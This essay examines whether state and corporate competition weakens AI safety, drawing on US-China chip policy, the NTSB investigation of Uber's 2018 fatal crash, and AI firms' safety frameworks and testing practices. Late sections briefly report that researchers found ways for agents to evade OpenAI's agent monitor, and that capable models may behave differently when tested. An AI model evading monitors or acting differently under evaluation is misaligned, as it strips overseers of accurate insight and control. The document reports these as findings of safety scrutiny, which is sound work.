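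In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technology. In September Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The administration officially justified the controls by citing Chinese weapons programmes and human rights abuses. The controls are much better evidence of racing than any speech, because they cost American companies sales.

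These documents and speeches don't show that safety suffered, and some people think a large lead makes AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could spend part of its lead on safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that this argument assumes the leader would choose to slow down and China would not start a war before the United States reached superintelligence. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want.

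On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a much lower price. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

That July the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticised the plan for depicting a contest with one finish line and one winner. The plan called for fewer regulations and discouraged state AI laws. It also proposed research on making AI more controllable and government tests of the most capable models, so the administration did not treat all safety work as an obstacle.

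American policy on chips has been less consistent. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues see such decisions as a sign that the government was not consistently racing. But David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended chip exports in the language of a race, saying that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". Officials have therefore cited the race to justify both restricting and allowing chip sales.

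The US tightened its policy again in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Such centres had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The two leaders spoke warmly, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they left their disputes over chips unresolved. Analysts interviewed for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) thought the new curbs would test the détente.

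### Decisions that cited the race

An executive order that Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The White House said the order's requirements would "threaten American technological leadership". A week later, Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

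This is the clearest case of a government dropping a safety measure and giving the race as its reason. But the race may not have been the original motive. In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1, the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. Its stated reasons were lost innovation and "Radical Leftwing ideas", with no mention of China.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the arms race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that month that the way to win was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Senate still removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order reads, "To win, United States AI companies must be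 free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." Many of the laws at risk concern matters such as discrimination and have little to do with the release of dangerous models.

California's bill SB 1047 was closer to what Dafoe had in mind, since it would have required companies to test powerful models before release. Opponents warned on a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm that it would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but he gave other reasons, including that it covered only the largest models and ignored whether companies used them in risky settings. A year later he signed a milder AI safety law. There is no good evidence that the argument about China decided the outcome of SB 1047.

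China has relaxed rules too. A draft of its 2023 regulations would have required companies to get a licence before offering generative AI. The final version dropped this requirement and another on accuracy, but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri sees this as another case of a government sacrificing regulation to compete, though he concedes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's reasons from its public statements. Ordinary economic policy could explain the change equally well.

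Abiri also doubts that such sacrifices achieve much, because the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The gap may be larger on harder work than on standard tests, but the test results still suggest that a few months gained by skipping safeguards could soon disappear.

In these decisions, governments removed or opposed checks that might have stopped the release of a dangerous system. None of the decisions shows a government pushing a developer to release a dangerous system that the developer would otherwise have held back. The harm Dafoe feared would come later, and competition between companies could cause it without help from governments.

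### Signs of restraint in late 2026

Chinese officials have become more open about the danger of losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers describe. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the government's AI safety framework warns that AI may accelerate its own development. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported.

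Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on such risks in a Chinese publication of that authority. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the essay does not call for slowing down and may express only the journal's own view. The essay shows that the party lets people discuss the danger in its most important journal, but this falls short of a change in policy.

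Trump's position is less clear. In September he said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November that "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he opposed it because it could harm innovation. On 20 November he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

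These statements conflict less than they seem to, because neither country would lose its place in a race if a limit bound both, though the United States might if the limit applied only to American companies. But neither government has said in any detail what the guardrails would be.

Other countries have tried to set common rules without the United States and China. On 9 November six governments, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within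 a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

Dafoe argued that an agreement would be more likely if both sides saw great danger in failing to agree, each could quickly check that the other was complying, and neither would lose much if the other cheated. The Chinese warnings and Trump's talk of guardrails suggest that both sides now see somewhat more danger, but they don't make compliance easier to check. Trust, which Dafoe also considered important, has probably declined since 2018, when he thought relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative.

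### Was the race unavoidable?

AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, so neither the US nor China can be sure what the other's systems can do, or whether the other has really slowed down. According to a Hoover Institution essay, mistrust between the two countries could intensify their military competition in AI and lead to "troubling compromises" on safety. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), produced with RAND, predicted that the wider rivalry would intensify the race.

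The policy has also continued through changes of president. Biden's officials had different advisers and industry allies from Trump's, but they also saw AI as a contest with China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios journalists who found the officials unusually blunt in private and wrote that every move and every risk was meant to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". If such different governments reached the same view, replacing one leader might not have changed it much.

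Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race for global dominance began as fiction and largely remains so. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but he found that almost everyone promoting the strong version of the story was in the West, and many of them stood to gain from investment or looser rules. He thought the real race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, was mainly between American companies.

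According to an article in Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only cautiously, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for one huge project. The article is not independent of Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, since its author was working with him on a paper about the same subject.

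Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is weaker if "race" is defined more broadly. Xi's speech about the high ground shows that Chinese leaders want to lead in AI, even if they aren't rushing to build superintelligence. A secret project might leave little trace in published plans. Chinese companies have also become more ambitious. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

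Rivalry between states explains the US chip controls better than lobbying does, because Nvidia, the company with the most to lose, opposed them. The industry was divided, however, as Anthropic supported the controls. Lobbying better explains the attacks on American safety rules. Companies have cited competition with China to argue for lighter regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. A government worried about China could also have kept Biden's reporting rule, since it would have learned more about what American companies were building.

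Claims that the US and China are in a race could still become self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that it is. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its action plan. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

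## The investigation of Uber's 2018 self-driving crash

Companies, like governments, may weaken safeguards to keep up with their rivals. The 2019 article's example was a crash on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Early commentators had blamed the "incredibly brittle" vision systems of self-driving cars. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected Herzberg early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They wrote that the engineers feared an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

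The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, finished its investigation nine months after the article appeared. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), supports part of this account, but the vision software had also failed.

### From detection to impact

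Uber's system recorded what it detected and how it responded:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The system reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.8 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
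| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The human operator took the steering wheel |

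The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict that she would keep walking into the car's path. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect this, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The sensors therefore detected Herzberg in time, as the article said, but the software didn't recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

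### Two disabled braking systems

Uber had restricted one emergency braking system and switched off another, though the article mentioned only one. When Uber's own software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It then braked hard only if it could still avoid the crash within preset limits. Otherwise it slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

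The missing second mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres a second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests found that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, so the distance it needed to stop was

19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Full braking at that instant could have stopped the car just before it reached Herzberg. If the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, the car would have hit her at roughly 15 mph instead of 39.

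The other system was Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British organisation, Thatcham Research, re-created the crash on a track with a standard Volvo, which either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

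### Why Uber disabled them

The NTSB reported technical reasons for both decisions. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Uber said it delayed its own software's braking because false alarms could cause needless, extreme manoeuvres. The danger was plausible, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded over the previous 18 months.

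But Uber solved these problems within nine months of the crash. It changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo to decide which system had priority, and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Uber could have solved the problems before testing at 45 mph on public roads, so the decision to go ahead looks hasty. The NTSB did not name competition as the reason, but that is only weak evidence against that motive, because the NTSB's job is to establish causes and not to assign blame.

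The main evidence for the motive came from a November 2018 Business Insider report, which drew on interviews with seven current and former employees. The employees said the unit's leaders feared that the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project, and wanted to give him a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 a product document set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a big public demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard.

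The email gave safety as the reason for the decision, though the timing is suggestive. Sudden manoeuvres could be dangerous if other drivers weren't paying attention, and the engineers expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. Business Insider concluded only that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part, to please the boss". Some employees thought the mistakes were less deliberate and blamed teams that didn't know what the others were doing.

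Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented this possible, partial motive as the explanation. Their claim about competitors has even less support. Business Insider described pressure to catch up with rivals but didn't report that engineers had disabled the brakes because they feared being compared with them. The threat to the unit may also have faded before the crash. ABC15, citing people familiar with the company, reported that participants left a company summit days before the crash convinced that Uber had to continue with self-driving cars. But the engineers had made their decision about four months earlier, when the threat may have seemed more serious.

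Competition is a more convincing explanation for Uber's decision in the autumn of 2017 to cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Uber told the NTSB that this let it put more cars on the road. According to Smart Cities Dive, Uber and other companies placed a high value on the number of miles their cars drove. Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, said Uber could have cut its test fleet by as much as 85% and still collected the safety data it needed. Uber later admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

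Uber had reason to feel behind its competitors. In one week of March 2017, people had to take over from its software every 0.8 miles, according to documents described in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017). But Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two safety drivers (Fortune, 2019), so competition did not force every company to save on staff, though it may have tempted them all to.

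### The operator, the company and the state

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to monitor the driving environment and the automated system. She was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone", which was streaming a television show. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

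The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It called these failings "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

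Some people at Uber recognised the danger. Miller emailed the unit's leaders five days before the crash to warn that operators needed better training, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he also proposed putting a second person back in each car.

The NTSB listed two further factors: Herzberg, who had taken methamphetamine, crossed the road outside a crosswalk, and Arizona did too little to oversee the tests. Arizona let companies test without applying for permission if someone was in the car. California already required a permit, and Pennsylvania introduced its own review after the crash. For tests above 25 mph, Pennsylvania asked for either a second operator or extra training. But Pennsylvania's process was voluntary, and Arizona had still not tightened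 its rules by November 2019.

These findings support the article's broader argument that fixing the technology or replacing one careless person would not have been enough. Uber had already caught other operators using their phones, so a replacement for Vasquez might well have been distracted too. But a different head of the unit could have kept two people in each car, as Cruise did. The replacement test therefore gives different results for the operator and her managers.

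### Who was prosecuted

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The prosecutor's office gave no reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). WAMC (2019) reported that another county had passed the case on because of a potential conflict of interest. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her alone in the car, and that a crash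 was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road.

Criminal responsibility therefore fell entirely on the person with the least control over how Uber ran its tests. The company still bore some blame. When staff asked about the unit's culture, Khosrowshahi told them "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. The NTSB can identify a weak safety culture without deciding whether anyone broke the law, but a prosecutor has to prove a crime.

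### Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

Cruise had kept two people in its cars in 2018, but by 2023 it was running cars in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first report to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and in November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a \$500,000 criminal fine.

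This time, the authorities punished the company, but for misleading investigators rather than for the injury. The case is weak evidence that competition led Cruise to mislead them. Cruise was expanding quickly in competition with Waymo, Google's sister company, and had a strong commercial reason to play down the crash, but even a company without rivals would want to keep its permits. A law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

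Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so a person must watch the road, as Vasquez was supposed to. In 2022, prosecutors charged a driver with vehicular manslaughter after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people. But in August 2025, a civil jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about \$243 million, including \$200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

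Such a verdict could change incentives in a way that Vasquez's prosecution could not, because it makes a company pay for relying on inattentive people. But it doesn't establish that competition led Tesla to design Autopilot as it did.

Waymo shows that a company in the same market can be much safer. According to its published data, its cars drove about 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025 and had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is too few miles to tell whether the cars also cause fewer deaths, since American drivers average little more than one death per 100 million miles. Waymo has had safety failures too. In December 2025, it recalled its software after cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

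No equally good figures exist for Uber's test cars or Cruise's, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Waymo's record is evidence against the idea that competition makes every developer equally dangerous. Waymo started earlier, and its rich parent company could tolerate years of losses. Uber was behind, and people in its self-driving unit feared it would be closed, so they may have felt much more pressure to cut corners than people at Waymo.

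## Company records on safety work under competition

The evidence about Uber's motives came from internal emails and interviews with staff. The developers of the most capable AI models leave a fuller public record because they publish safety frameworks, which are rules for testing and safeguarding their models. Some of these rules mention competitors, so they can help test an old prediction about how a race between developers affects safety.

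### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, effort spent on safety slows a team down, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of avoiding disaster.

Suppose two teams know how far apart they are. Each values building safe AI itself at 1, a disaster at 0, and safe AI built by its rival at 0.5. The leader's head start is worth 30 percentage points of safety, so if the leader accepts a 60% chance of avoiding disaster, the follower can draw level only by accepting 30%. Racing then gains the follower nothing, because

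0.3 × 1 = 0.6 × 0.5

If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by cutting corners and overtaking. The leader therefore stops at a safety level of 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. With a head start worth only 10 points, the leader stops at 20%, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Hostility also lowers safety. If each team placed no value on its rival's success, the leader would stop at 30% even with a 30-point lead.

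More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's progress. AI developers now get such information constantly from public rankings of their models.

The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, all of whom can make carelessness expensive. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made the more modest claim that competition can lead companies to invest less in safety than they would without it. Two of the three worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper treated the problem as one that companies could partly solve, for instance by sharing research and opening their work to oversight.

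Nobody can observe what OpenAI would spend on safety if it had no rivals. The most convincing evidence that competition reduces safety work would be a record of one company cutting a safeguard as a rival caught up, citing the rival as its reason, and restoring the safeguard after pulling ahead. A published rule that ties safeguards to competitors is weaker evidence, because it shows that the company considers competition in its planning but not that it has skipped a test.

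### Rules that mention competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would have to confirm that the rival had done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

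A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding dangerous help if criminals can already get it from a rival's model. But the least careful developer's safeguards then become the minimum for the others. Suppose a rival's safeguards block 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 95%. As long as OpenAI judged that the total risk had hardly changed, it could in principle drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. Every other developer could reason the same way about its own small contribution.

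Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on this clause when it appeared. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any adjustment under it. However, rivals can also influence OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because the internal group that judges whether safeguards are sufficient must consider the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI isn't required to announce when this changes a decision.

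Anthropic has changed its rules more. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

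Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, citing competition. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

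Anthropic's current promises depend on where its rivals stand. The firmest ones concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every close competitor has strong protections | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
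| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak protections | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic has left itself free to decide what to do in the last situation, which Armstrong and colleagues expected to be the most dangerous. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

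These documents are unusually direct evidence that competition changes what companies are willing to promise, but weaker evidence that models have become more dangerous as a result. Anthropic loosened the commitment in advance, saying the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It also added requirements, including regular reports on the risks of its models and outside review of those reports. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure may do better to make a smaller one it will keep. Still, a firm promise to pause would have been most useful under the conditions that led Anthropic to withdraw it.

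Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's rules are less settled. It announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but by early December it appears not to have published a replacement for the April 2025 version. OpenAI had expected to update that version before any of its models reached the highest danger level, "Critical". But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which gave Astra that rating for hacking on 1 September, still linked to the old framework.

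Law now limits how far companies can weaken such voluntary rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's and the European Union's AI laws. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, though OpenAI still mostly decides what is acceptable.

### Shorter tests and late reports

The best-documented case linking competition to shortened safety testing is OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI acknowledged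 that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. It published the model's full safety report on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

This fits the race models well, since a company shortened its tests to beat a named competitor. But much of the account depends on anonymous employees, and the shorter tests have not led to any severe harm of the kind the framework covers.

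In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model, while one GPT-4 tester had been given six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. The framework it published that month supports both accounts, because OpenAI wrote in it that more frequent releases called for tests that "work well for a faster cadence of model deployment". Automated tests can check more in a week than people could in a month, but they are better at measuring known dangers than at finding new ones.

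Other companies have published safety reports late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. Because of these delays, outsiders couldn't check the tests while millions of people were already using the models. Neither company blamed competition, and a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late.

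### What departing staff have said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote in a post quoted by Hopkins (2026) in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The Center for AI Safety reported that Hubinger put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models low-risk.

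David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in *The Atlantic* that the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main objection, that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

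Robinson's account is better evidence than Coxon's on whether safety work was rushed, because producing the reports was his job. Coxon trained models, so he could describe the companies' aims better than the quality of their tests. Hubinger's agreement is valuable because employees have little to gain by exaggerating their own company's faults. Criticising the company puts at risk their standing in it and often the value of their shares.

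Testimony of this kind can show that well-placed people thought the pace was too fast, but it can't easily show that competition was the cause. A company with no close rival might also hurry, to satisfy investors or because its leaders believe that AI will cure diseases. The people who resign are also not a representative sample of the staff. Those who think the precautions are adequate seldom say so publicly, although many of them own shares, which gives them a reason to be optimistic. A dated memo asking for another month of tests, with a reply that mentioned a competitor's launch, would be better evidence of competitive pressure than resignations are.

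On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading companies. Whether this is good advice depends on the replacement test. If competition determines what a company does, careful employees change little by staying, and they can at least warn the public by leaving. But if individuals can still delay a launch or insist on better monitoring, the company may replace those who leave with people who won't. Uber's managers could decide how many people sat in each test car, and the events of August 2026 suggest that OpenAI's leaders have similar discretion.

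### Pauses, assessors and grades

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model then still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, it paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported that in late September OpenAI also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1, over security worries.

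A simple race model doesn't predict that a company with close rivals will stop training, but the pauses were short. OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the finished model, is dated 3 September, only 27 days after the first warning. That is fast for safety work on a danger level that no OpenAI model had reached before, though the card includes outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory.

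The new monitoring may matter more than the pauses. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes software that checks every token the model processes and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing power required. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do about 20% more training with the same computers, so OpenAI has accepted a competitive disadvantage.

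Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside organisations access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

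With such access, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constantin. Unlike bank examiners, the assessors work at the companies' invitation and have no legal power to order changes.

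The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, publishes grades that an independent panel of experts gives AI companies for their safety practices.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

None of these companies' overall grades fell during a year of intense competition, which counts against the idea that rivalry steadily erodes safety work. But the institute changed some of its criteria between editions, and a company can improve its grade partly by disclosing more. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people.

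### How effort can grow and still fall behind

A company can spend more on safety every year and still become less safe if its models improve faster than its precautions. Suppose its AI agents take a million actions a day and its staff can review 10,000 of them, or 1%. A year later, it has tripled its review staff, who now review 30,000 actions a day, but the agents take ten million. The company could truthfully report that it had tripled its safety effort, even though the share of actions reviewed had fallen to 0.3%.

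Safety work also becomes harder as models become more capable. A weak chatbot needs tests for what it might tell a user, but an agent that can break into networks needs monitoring even before release. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Monitoring that takes a fixed share of computing power is more reassuring than a larger safety team because it grows automatically with the amount of training. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Fortune reported the following year that the team never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

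Total spending on safety isn't enough to tell whether competition has weakened safety. That would require companies to publish safety spending as a share of all research spending, or the proportion of agents' actions that they check, and few give comparable figures for either.

### The break-ins during tests

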